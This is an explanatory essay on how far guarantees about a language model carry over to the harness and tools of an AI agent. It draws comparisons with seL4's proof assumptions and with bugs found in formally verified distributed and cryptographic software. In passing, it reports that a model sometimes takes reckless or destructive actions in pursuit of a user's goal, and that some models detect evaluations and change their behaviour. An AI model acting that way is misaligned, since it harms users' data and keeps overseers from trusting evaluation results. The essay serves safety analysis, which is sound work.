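# Do Guarantees About an AI Model's Decisions Survive Its Scaffolding and Tools?

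## Models, harnesses and what a guarantee covers

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, with the result of each step feeding into the next. According to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), coding agents appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025. Many of the safety claims that developers and researchers make about agents are claims about the model inside, such as what it will refuse, choose or write. But an agent also contains ordinary software that writes the model's input, carries out its requests and keeps its records, and claims about the model usually don't cover that software. Engineers who proved operating systems, compilers and cryptographic libraries correct faced a similar gap between the component they had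 proved and the hardware and programs around it, and their ways of handling it may help with agents.

### The parts of an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns probabilities for the next token, a word or a fragment of one. A program draws one token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until a full reply has built up. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the model as a function $\mathcal{M}: V^C \to \Delta(V)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary, $C$ is the number of tokens the model can take in, and $\Delta(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product,

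$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{M}(s^{(\ell-1)})[y_\ell],$$

with $s^{(\ell-1)}$ standing for the text as it is just before the draw of token $\ell$. So for the purposes of a safety argument a model is a rule from an input text to a distribution over output texts, and its decision procedure is the rule by which it selects an output given its input. Gunsilius and colleagues draw out two consequences. The same input can produce different outputs, and the model's parameters stay fixed during use, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless some program feeds it back in as text.

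A model alone cannot edit a file, run a test or recall yesterday's session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). The software that supplies these abilities is called a harness, or scaffold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it in the glossary for its coding agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records the same broad usage and a narrower one, in which the scaffold is the material the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and the harness is the code that runs the agent's loop. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, drop the distinction because a running harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. The broad sense suits a question about safety,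 since a fault in either the instructions or the loop can cause the same harm, such as the loss of a file.

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tries to pin the word down with four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. While a task is running, the system must have

- a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation;
- a tool interface through which the model can alter an outside environment (reading alone fails the test);
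- management of the model's input that depends on the content of the task, and does more than cut off old text when space runs out;
- at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on the number of tool calls.

This test excludes inline code completion, fixed pipelines whose steps never change in response to what happens, and evaluation harnesses, which run an agent on test tasks and score the results afterwards. Six well-known coding agents pass, though Macedo concedes that this was almost certain because all six were already known to be harnesses.

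Under Macedo's condition about control, a bare loop that passes every request straight to the machine does not count as a harness. This is awkward because a guarantee about the model has the least support in that case. The condition is still useful because it distinguishes a limit that depends on the model complying from one that holds regardless.

Gertler and colleagues use a less demanding definition of a harness, as the software layer between the model and its environment. This excludes the model's weights and training data, as well as the files or systems the agent works on. They divide the harness into eight components: orchestration and planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification and logging, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. They separate sandboxing from permissions because a process in an intact sandbox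 can still destroy the work inside it. The sandbox sets a boundary that the process cannot cross, while permissions determine which actions inside that boundary need someone's approval.

Developers now train models with particular harnesses, which makes the effects of the model and the harness harder to separate. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude's training included thousands of successful runs with the exact tool formats the company publishes, and that Claude calls those tools more reliably than a customer's own equivalents. A property measured in one harness may therefore belong partly to the combination of model and harness, and the same model can score several times higher on a task in one harness than in another.

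### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles a turn from start to finish. In its example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness puts this request at the end of a list that also contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, any instructions the user has saved, and the current working directory. OpenAI's server then arranges the list into the prompt that the model receives.

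Part of the text the model emits is a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the arguments are the directory to run in and a command that prints the README file. Nothing has happened on the user's computer yet. Anthropic tells developers that "the model never runs anything on its own." A parser, often on the provider's server, extracts the call from the model's text and turns it into a data object. Then a tool wrapper, the code responsible for that tool, checks the object against any rules the developer wrote, passes the command to the real program and collects the output. All the steps from output text to a change in the world make up the action translation, and the change itself is the effect.

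The harness appends the tool's output to the list and sends the whole list again. This output is the only information the model receives about what the tool did. Claude, for example, receives the developer's description of a tool and the result that the developer's code returns, but never the code. If the description is wrong, or the code reports success when the command failed, the model's next output will be based on false information.

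The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Each pass lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens, so the harness also has to manage memory. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the long history with a shorter list of items that represents it, a process called compaction. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness with much the same cycle, including a check for overflow after each tool result. Some harnesses also store notes outside the model and insert them into the prompts of later sessions.

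### Four things that go by the name of guarantee

Strictly, a guarantee is a claim, backed by proof, statistics or tests, that a component has some property whenever stated assumptions hold. For a model's decision procedure, the word covers four different kinds of claim.

A theorem about an idealised decision rule can be proved without reference to a trained network. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, analyses a game in which an assistant may disable its off switch and act, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. Nayebi proves that any policy that exactly maximises a certain weighted sum of five utilities, with enough of the weight on deference to the human, waits whenever waiting is possible. Whether a given language model maximises that sum, or comes near enough, is a separate empirical question.

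Verification software works from a trained network's actual weights. Given a region of possible inputs, it either proves that every input in the region leads to an acceptable output or finds a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on benchmarks that include a collision-detection network with five inputs and 13,000 parameters, and two small vision transformers, which are image models of the same broad design as language models. Their makers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and none is a large language model. Size is one obstacle to verifying language models. Another is that a useful property would have to cover an enormous range of possible texts,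 whereas the image benchmarks cover tiny changes to one picture.

A statistical bound gives up certainty in exchange for reach. Nazeri and colleagues fix one prompt, sample many replies, and have a classifier or a person label each one harmful or harmless. They then compute limits on the true probability of harm with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method for proportions. If none of $n$ replies is harmful, the upper limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

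$$\overline{p} = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

At 99 per cent confidence, a thousand clean samples put the limit at about 0.53 per cent, and it takes some 5.3 million to bring it down to one in a million. The result also holds only for that prompt at that temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. With the same model and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. An agent is badly placed to rely on such a bound, because every tool result changes the prompt. (The paper's own new method computes lower limits, which can establish that a model is unsafe to some degree but never that it is safe.)

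Evidence from training and evaluations, the last of the four kinds, is by far the most common for large language models. Developers train the model towards the behaviour they want, test it in many situations and report how often it behaves that way. Anthropic's assessment of its model Mythos 5.1 covers malicious coding requests, an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Such tests find real differences between models, but also exceptions to the intended behaviour. Anthropic reports that the earlier Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, so even clean results are somewhat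 weaker evidence than they seem.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes bad outputs rarer but does not guarantee their absence. So what is called a "guarantee" for a large language model is often not one. For whole agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans over a whole task.

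### The scratch folder

Suppose, though, that someone did have a real guarantee about a model. A user, Ana, asks an agent to tidy her computer. It may delete things only in a scratch folder, `/home/ana/scratch`, where she keeps files she doesn't mind losing. The harness gives the model a delete tool that takes one argument, a path (the text that gives a file's location). Researchers have shown conclusively that the model never emits a delete call naming a path outside the scratch folder. Does this guarantee keep Ana's other files safe?

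The result alone is not enough, because it is about a string of characters in the model's output, and Ana cares about what is on her disk. Several things can come between that output and the disk.

- The scratch folder may contain a link, an entry that points to another place on the disk, so that a call to delete `/home/ana/scratch/archive/tax.pdf` removes a file that really sits among Ana's documents.
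- The wrapper may paste the path into a shell command without quotation marks, in which case the shell splits `/home/ana/scratch/old photos` at the space and deletes a second item, named `photos`, from whatever directory the command runs in.
- The researchers may have tested only prompts that contain Ana's rule about the folder, and a compaction two hundred steps into the job may drop the rule from the summary.
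- A different model may answer, as happens when safety classifiers flag a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 takes over, according to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
- The agent may have some other tool that moves or overwrites files, and in Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool.

All of these failures can happen without the model violating the guarantee. In the cases of the link, the unquoted path and the extra tool, the result about the model is still true, but the file is lost. The extra tool can overwrite the file without a delete call. After the compaction, an assumption behind the result no longer holds, and after the switch to Opus 4.8, the result applies to a model that is no longer running.

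These seem to be ordinary bugs with ordinary fixes. The wrapper can quote the path and resolve links before it deletes anything, and the harness can exclude Ana's rule from compaction and check which model replied. But each fix is in software outside the model, so someone has to list the fixes, check each one and worry about what the list leaves out. A wrapper strict enough to refuse every file outside the folder might also make the guarantee about the model unnecessary.

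Whether a guarantee carries over also depends on which inputs it covers. If it covers every possible input text, no change the harness makes to the prompt can break it, and only the steps between the model's output and its effects remain in doubt. If it covers only some inputs, the harness must also keep the model's input among them. The general question is which properties of the model carry over to the agent, and under what conditions.

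## What a proof about a system assumes about hardware and surroundings

The widely studied operating-system kernel seL4 has a guarantee that covers every input it could receive. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only a few essential jobs, such as controlling access to memory and passing messages between programs. File systems, network software and almost all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

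In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code follow their specification whatever the programs running on it do. They modelled those programs as able to make any change to the memory they can access, so the proof covers honest, buggy and malicious programs. The proof still depends on assumptions about the machine, which the developers list publicly.

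### Refinement

seL4's specification describes, in formal logic, what each kernel operation does, and leaves open how. The proof shows that the C code refines the specification, meaning that every behaviour of the code is one that the specification allows. If $B$ stands for a set of possible behaviours, then

$$B(\text{code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}).$$

The scheduler decides which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next. The top-level specification allows it to idle or to pick any thread that is ready to run. A more detailed specification requires it to choose by priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns. The C code implements that rule with arrays and pointers. Klein and colleagues proved that the detailed specification refines the top-level one and that the C code refines the detailed one, so the C code also refines the top-level specification.

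The proof works one step at a time. The researchers define a relation $\sim$ between states of the code and states of the specification. For example, it might match a linked list in memory with the tree it represents. They show that whenever $s \sim \sigma$ and the code moves from $s$ to $s'$, the specification can move from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$ with $s' \sim \sigma'$. So if the code and the specification start in matching states, the specification can match the code at every later step.

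Many properties of the specification also hold for the code without a separate proof, including any property of the form "if $P$ holds before this operation, $Q$ holds after it". In *Provable Security*, Klein, Murray and colleagues report that proving integrity (no program can change data without authorisation) from the specification took less than ten person-months. They estimate that the proof would have taken at least 25 person-years without the specification.

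Secrecy is harder to carry over from a specification to the code that implements it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a specification allows a program to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. Code that chooses the value according to a secret bit obeys this specification on every run, but anyone who reads the variable learns the secret. Klein and colleagues had to remove such free choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality. So even when a proof connects code to its specification, not every property of the specification holds for the code.

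Refinement also does not protect against mistakes in the specification. When the team checked seL4's specification against ordinary rules of access control, they found that it let a program with a read-only right over a thread gain the right to modify that thread.

### What the proof leaves out

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. The verification boundary is the line between what a proof covers and what people take on trust. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out that boundary in seven entries.

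C can't express some operations, such as saving the processor's registers when a program calls the kernel. Programmers write these in assembly language, one processor instruction at a time. The ARM version of the kernel has about 340 lines of assembly, and the proof assumes they are correct.

The proof holds only if the processor behaves as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. Klein and colleagues remark that the list of known faults is often one of the longer sections in a processor's manual. They also used a development board that kept sending interrupts (signals from devices) after the kernel had switched them off. This never happens in the formal model, so the code that handles such interrupts appears useless there, but deleting it would have made the kernel worse on that board.

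A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, and recently used address translations in a translation lookaside buffer. The kernel has to clear these at the right times. If it withdraws a program's access to some memory but an old translation remains in the buffer, the program may still be able to access it. The proof assumes that the assembly routines that do this clearing work correctly and have no other effect on the kernel.

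About 1,200 lines of boot code set up the kernel when the machine starts. The proof assumes that the kernel has already been loaded and is in a consistent state. It shows only that each good state leads to another, so a mistake in the boot code could mean that the theorem, though still true, doesn't apply to the running kernel.

**Virtual memory.** The kernel uses address translation to keep programs apart, and the proof covers this. But the kernel's own reads and writes also go through address translation. The developers assume that memory looks simple and consistent from inside the kernel, and they support this assumption by proving a set of conditions that they worked out by hand. The proof software does not check that the set is complete, and the developers tell readers "you have to trust us" on this point.

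**Direct memory access.** Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that they are absent or well behaved.

The confidentiality proof assumes that the formal model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers know this is false. For example, the model does not represent time, so it leaves out side channels in which one program can learn about another from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model.

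The developers think proofs could in principle replace most of these assumptions. They had already proved an earlier version of the boot code against a detailed specification, and other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management. The main constraint was effort. The original proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel, and *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) puts the cost of verifying the C code at $350 a line.

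### A disk controller that overwrites the kernel

Suppose a driver for a disk controller runs as an ordinary program on seL4. Whenever the driver reads or writes memory, the processor's memory management unit looks up the address in tables that the kernel maintains, and blocks access to any address the driver has no right to use. This protection is the basis of seL4's security.

Copying a large file through the processor would keep it busy for a long time, so disk, network and USB controllers can move data to and from memory by themselves, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The driver writes a memory address into the controller's registers, and the controller copies the data to that address. The transfer bypasses the processor's memory management unit.

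If the address lies inside the kernel's own memory, the controller overwrites the kernel with data from the disk. This can happen even though the driver itself has not written outside its own memory and the kernel has executed every instruction correctly. The proof about the kernel's code is still correct, but the machine no longer holds that code. An attacker who controlled the driver could take over the machine by choosing both the address and the data. Haglund and Guanciale (2022), in *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA*, consider such attacks a serious threat because these drivers are complex and tend to have bugs.

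In December 2015, a user on the seL4 mailing list described nearly this case and asked how seL4 prevents it. Gerwin Klein, lead author of the seL4 papers, replied that it doesn't and that in general no kernel can, which is why the absence of harmful DMA is an assumption that people have to check for their own systems. They can check it in three ways.

- They can give programs no access to DMA devices at all, which is sometimes enough for a simple system.
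- They can verify the driver, or simply trust it, along with the device. Stewart and Malecha (2025), in *Verified ZynqMP DMA Driver in Concurrent Separation Logic*, present a verified driver for a real DMA device, built for a different microkernel. A proof of this kind needs its own assumptions about how the device behaves.
- They can confine the device with an IOMMU, a second memory management unit that sits between devices and memory and is under the kernel's control.

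Confinement looks like the best of these, and Klein recommends it. But seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the kernel versions that support the hardware it needs as unverified. So a system builder has to either keep the proved kernel and trust the driver, or confine the driver and use a kernel that is partly outside the proof.

On modern chips, the assumption may also cover far more than a disk controller. Meier, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, point out that a single chip now contains many small processors, each running its own firmware, which the chip's owner often cannot inspect. Some of these processors can reach main memory, so seL4's assumption that DMA devices do not misbehave could cover more code than the whole kernel contains. Meier and colleagues propose formally describing which parts of a chip can reach which memory, assuming the worst where the documentation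 is unclear. They would then derive, for each piece of software, whether it is unable to reach the kernel's memory or whether the kernel has to trust it.

A protected interface is reliable only if every effect passes through it, a condition called complete mediation. Ana's agent does not meet this condition if a second tool can overwrite the files that the delete tool protects.

### Moving an assumption inside the proof

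In 2009, the list also included the compiler, which translates C code into the binary instructions the processor runs, and the linker, which joins the translated pieces into one file. A bug in either could have produced a faulty kernel from correct C code.

The team first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, but the verified kernel crashed when built with it. The linker instructions had relied on behavior of the previous compiler, GCC, that the C standard does not guarantee. This was easy to fix, but a less obvious problem remained. Both proofs were sound, but the assumptions of one did not match what the other had established. Kernel programmers deliberately break the C standard in a few places, for example by treating a number as a memory address, and CompCert's theorem seems to apply only to programs that follow the standard.

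The approach that worked was to check the compiler's output rather than the compiler itself. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, starts from the finished binary and uses a formal model of the ARM instruction set to work out what each function does. Automatic tools then try to prove that each binary function refines the matching C function. With GCC at a moderate level of optimisation, this succeeded for every function in the original C proof, except the hardware routines that the proof already assumed were correct. At the higher level that the developers normally use, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014.

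The binary proof still assumes that the checking tools have no bug that would make them miss a mismatch. Klein and colleagues call this a huge improvement over trusting a whole compiler and linker, and that seems right, since a compiler bug now does harm only if the checker also misses it. The binary proof has covered 64-bit RISC-V processors since 2021, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021). On 64-bit ARM and Intel-type processors, the proof stops at the C code, so users still have to trust the compiler.

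Until 2016, the proof also assumed that all the memory the kernel hands out was ordinary memory. But some addresses lead to the control registers of devices, which do not behave like memory. CSIRO's *Introducing Device Untyped Memory in seL4* (2016) explains that a mistake in a trusted set-up program could therefore crash the verified kernel. The developers gave device registers their own type, added checks to the code and extended the formal model to match. The proof now rules out this kind of crash whatever the set-up program does.

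### Requirements about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers on software requirements, developed a general three-part way to describe the gap between a correct program and a good outcome.

- The requirement $R$ is what people want to be true in the world.
- The specification $S$ is what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of the signals it receives and sends.
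- The domain assumptions $W$ are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does.

The software is fit for its purpose if the machine meets $S$, the assumptions in $W$ are true, and together they entail the requirement:

$$W, S \vdash R.$$

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula. A program proof like seL4's establishes that the machine meets $S$, but the requirement concerns only the environment outside the machine, which Zave calls "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

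An accident at Warsaw airport on 14 September 1993 shows how $W$ can fail while the machine meets $S$. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 was landing in heavy rain. Ground spoilers and reverse thrust from the engines help an A320 slow down. The spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Using either system in the air could be disastrous, so the software had to keep both locked until the aeroplane was on the ground. Because it could not detect this directly, it released the spoilers if each main landing leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs.

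In Zave and Jackson's terms, $R$ was that the spoilers should be available when, and only when, the aeroplane is on the runway. $S$ was that the software should release them when the sensors report enough weight or wheel speed. $R$ followed from $S$ only if $W$ included the claim that an aeroplane on the runway presses on both legs or spins its wheels.

The crew had been warned of a crosswind and came in with the right wing low, so the right landing-gear leg touched down about nine seconds before the left. In the meantime the wheels slid over a film of water without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the spoilers and reverse thrust stayed locked while the aeroplane travelled some 750 metres along the runway. It ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes and named the design of the braking system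 as a contributing factor. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded without preventing the accident.

Ana's case has the same structure. $R$ is that her other files survive, and the guarantee about the model supplies part of $S$, namely that no delete call names a path outside the scratch folder. $R$ follows only if $W$ includes the assumption that every path beginning with the folder's name leads to a file inside it, and that assumption is false if the folder contains a link to somewhere outside.

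### Proofs about models of machines

Some philosophers have taken this gap as a reason to doubt program verification altogether. James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that the idea equivocates between an algorithm, which is a logical structure one can prove things about, and a program running in a computer. The running program is a physical process, and its behaviour depends on causes that no deduction can settle. He concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory.

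In 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) asks whether a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented this, and argues that such proofs should not reassure anyone. Designers write a program based on a model of the world. A proof can show that the program fits the model, but not that the model fits the world, so it would not reveal an omission such as the moon.

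Fetzer's conclusion seems too strong. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the theorems of physics are also about simplified models, yet they still predict what happens in the world. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument refutes only the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers don't claim this, and they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the unverified versions of the kernel, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. Testing alone would not be enough either, because software can fail on one input among billions.

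Smith's point is harder to answer, and the seL4 developers accept it. They write that some basic assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check these by other means. They defend the proof because it makes the checking manageable. Anyone who wants to trust the kernel can concentrate on a few specific items instead of examining thousands of lines of code for any kind of mistake. The project's record lends this some support, since the developers report no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but small ones in every class of unverified code.

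This defence works better for some assumptions than for others. One careful engineer can read 340 lines of assembly, but no one can examine the firmware of every device on a modern chip in the same way, or list all the ways timing might reveal a secret. Checking those last two assumptions is open-ended work, even though they are short to state.

The defence also depends on the list being complete. The proof software checks this for the C code by reading in every function that the kernel can call, and the whole proof fails unless each one has either a proof or an explicit assumption. There is no such check for the hardware and the world beyond it, so the developers had to think of caches, melting chips and disk controllers themselves. Anyone who writes a similar list for an agent will have to think of links, unquoted paths and lost summaries.

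## Where verified systems failed and where they held

Several researchers have tried to find out which assumptions are likely to be false by looking for bugs in software that already had a proof. An engineer could not learn this even from a complete list of assumptions.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data, and a protocol keeps the copies in agreement when machines crash or messages go missing. These protocols are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like one reliable server. Chapar is a simple database whose users should never see an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the message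 it answers.

The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and ran the systems under a fuzzer, a program that subjects software to many unusual inputs or conditions. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months searching both the proved and unproved parts, and the search included mistakes in the protocols.

Researchers found 16 bugs in verified systems, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects a verified component to the operating system or network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

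One of Verdi's bugs was in how its server read client requests from the network. Clients send requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. A single read returns whatever bytes have arrived so far, and Verdi's server treated those bytes as a complete request. If only part of the request had arrived, the server failed to decode it and crashed. The fix is to keep reading until the request is complete.

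Another bug let a client hide extra commands inside a request. Verdi separated commands with line breaks and the parts of a command with spaces, but it did not distinguish these from line breaks and spaces in the client's own text. If a client asked for the value stored under a key that contained a line break and then a second valid command, the server split the request at the line break and ran both commands.

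It also sent two replies. The client expected one and could match replies to requests only by order, so every later answer was one place behind. In the researchers' test, the client had stored `value1` under `key1`, `value2` under `key2` and so on. After the injected command, requesting `key1` returned `value2`, requesting `key2` returned `value1`, and requesting `key3` returned `value2`. The wrapper that pastes Ana's path into a shell command without quotation marks has the same kind of flaw.

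Verdi's disk code could also lose data. It saved a snapshot every thousand events, but it emptied the old one before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash at that moment destroyed both.

One crash came from code that Verdi's developers had generated from their proof. A function that lists the entries a lagging server has missed calls itself once per entry, and it ran out of stack memory when there were more than 500,000 entries to list. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably count this among the shim-layer bugs, as a fault in the runtime, though the distinction may not matter to someone whose server has crashed.

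The tool bugs were in a way more alarming, because they could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed the notice after that line if the underlying prover had crashed. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, and the build tool then accepted any program, including one that asserted something false.

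The main specification bug concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and the server should not carry it out twice. IronFleet's server handled this correctly, but its specification did not require it to. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the omission and did not consider the handling of repeated requests part of the property they had set out to prove.

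For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from four unverified distributed systems over one year. Twelve concerned the protocol, and each system had at least one. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the three verified systems had no known protocol bugs after months of searching, which is a good result. IronFleet, which left the least code unverified, also had no shim-layer bugs.

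Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A mistake in proved code can violate the proved property only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas in the shim layer a single mistake is enough.

### Testing only the interfaces

The interface code was typically a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built PK, a toolkit that tests only what surrounds the verified code.

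Verdi's shim layer was tested by connecting it to small test programs in place of the verified code. These programs check that messages arrive as sent and that the log of past operations survives a crash. While they run, a fuzzer duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors, all of which the rules of the operating system and network permit.

PK tests a specification by disabling random pieces of the implementation and rerunning the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. PK tests the verifier by giving it proofs that should fail.

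The toolkit, PK, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, an assertion in a Chapar example that could never fail, and a verifier that reported success when the user interrupted it. The researchers designed PK around bugs they already knew, so this figure does not measure how well it would find new ones. But the method needs few resources, and it would suit an agent's tool wrapper because testers can send the wrapper made-up tool calls without running a model.

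### Wrong specifications in cryptographic code

Cryptographic libraries are a harder test, because people use them in products. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries maintained by the company Cryspen. Libcrux provides basic cryptographic operations, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. Hpke-rs uses such operations to encrypt messages to a public key. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code, and one of those nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

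Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises.

- Instructions specific to one kind of processor may behave differently from the model used in the proof. Libcrux's substitute for a missing Arm instruction passed the wrong arguments, so the same seed gave different keys on different machines.
- Code that calls a proved routine may leave out a check or ignore an error. Hpke-rs did not reject a shared secret consisting entirely of zeros, which an attacker could force by sending a malicious key.
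- A specification may be consistent but omit something users need, such as the rule in some cryptocurrencies that a signature has only one valid form.
- The code that assembles proved routines into a complete function may apply them in the wrong order or to the wrong variable.
- The specification or the proof may itself be wrong.

Four of the thirteen vulnerabilities were of the last type. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company, gives the details of three. One concerns a step in ML-KEM that expands a number $y$ of $d$ bits back to its full range. With $q = 3329$, the standard requires

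$$\left\lfloor \frac{q\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor,$$

where the added $2^{d-1}$ makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Libcrux's specification added 1664 instead, the right constant for the reverse operation just above it in the file. Expanding zero should give zero, but when $d = 1$ the specification gives 832.

The code that users run has the correct formula, so trying to prove that it met the specification would have exposed the specification's mistake. But the project's build settings made the proof checker accept that module without checking it. The same setting hid a missing step in the specification of encryption. Another module contained a false lemma that numbers up to 4095 fit in a single bit. By default, the checker skipped that module too because its proofs were slow, but Cryspen's status page listed it as verified.

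In these three cases, people relied on proofs that no machine had checked, so the cases don't show that a checked proof can coexist with a wrong program. In contrast, the fourth case, described in Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), involved a wrong rule for an instruction on Intel-type processors. According to Red Sky Alliance, the rule multiplied a number by itself instead of by a second number. The proofs took this rule as an axiom, and running the proof checker would not have compared it with a real processor. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains that the team verifying Microsoft's SymCrypt library does make this comparison, by running its modelled instructions alongside the real ones and looking for differences.

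In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first version of Kobeissi's paper, which did not yet include the four specification and proof bugs. He accepts that bugs keep appearing in platform code and wrappers, and says this is why verified libraries still need review and testing. He adds that libcrux is a pre-release library whose documentation lists which parts have proofs. He also cites HACL*, an older library he worked on, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code.

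Bhargavan wrote that no one had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and Symbolic Software published its three examples in response. He was right in a narrow sense, because the running code was correct in all three. But he also wrote that every change to the repository must be verified again, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that ever turned on the slow proofs, so the criticism seems fair on that point. Kobeissi is not neutral, because his company has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, but anyone can check these findings against the public code. He also finds the same five types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, where the developers run their proofs automatically and state more clearly what the proofs cover.

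### When the proof is about a translation

Many verification tools translate a program into another language and reason about the translation. Cryspen's tool, hax, translates Rust code into F*, a language designed for proofs, in 35 stages. The theorem is therefore about the F* version, not the Rust version that users run. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of gap between the two versions: the translation can change the program's meaning, the proof library can leave an operation undefined, and developers can insert facts without proving them.

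He wrote five example programs to demonstrate these gaps. One implements ChaCha20, a cipher that scrambles data by rotating the bits of numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The proof library declares that rotation takes two numbers and returns a number, but doesn't define which number. A broken cipher that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would therefore pass the same verification. Tests against published examples would catch this mistake, so the gap matters most to someone who relies on the proof instead of tests.

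Another example uses a command that makes the prover assume a statement is true. Kobeissi's code sets a bit to one and then assumes it is zero. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover accepts every later claim in the function.

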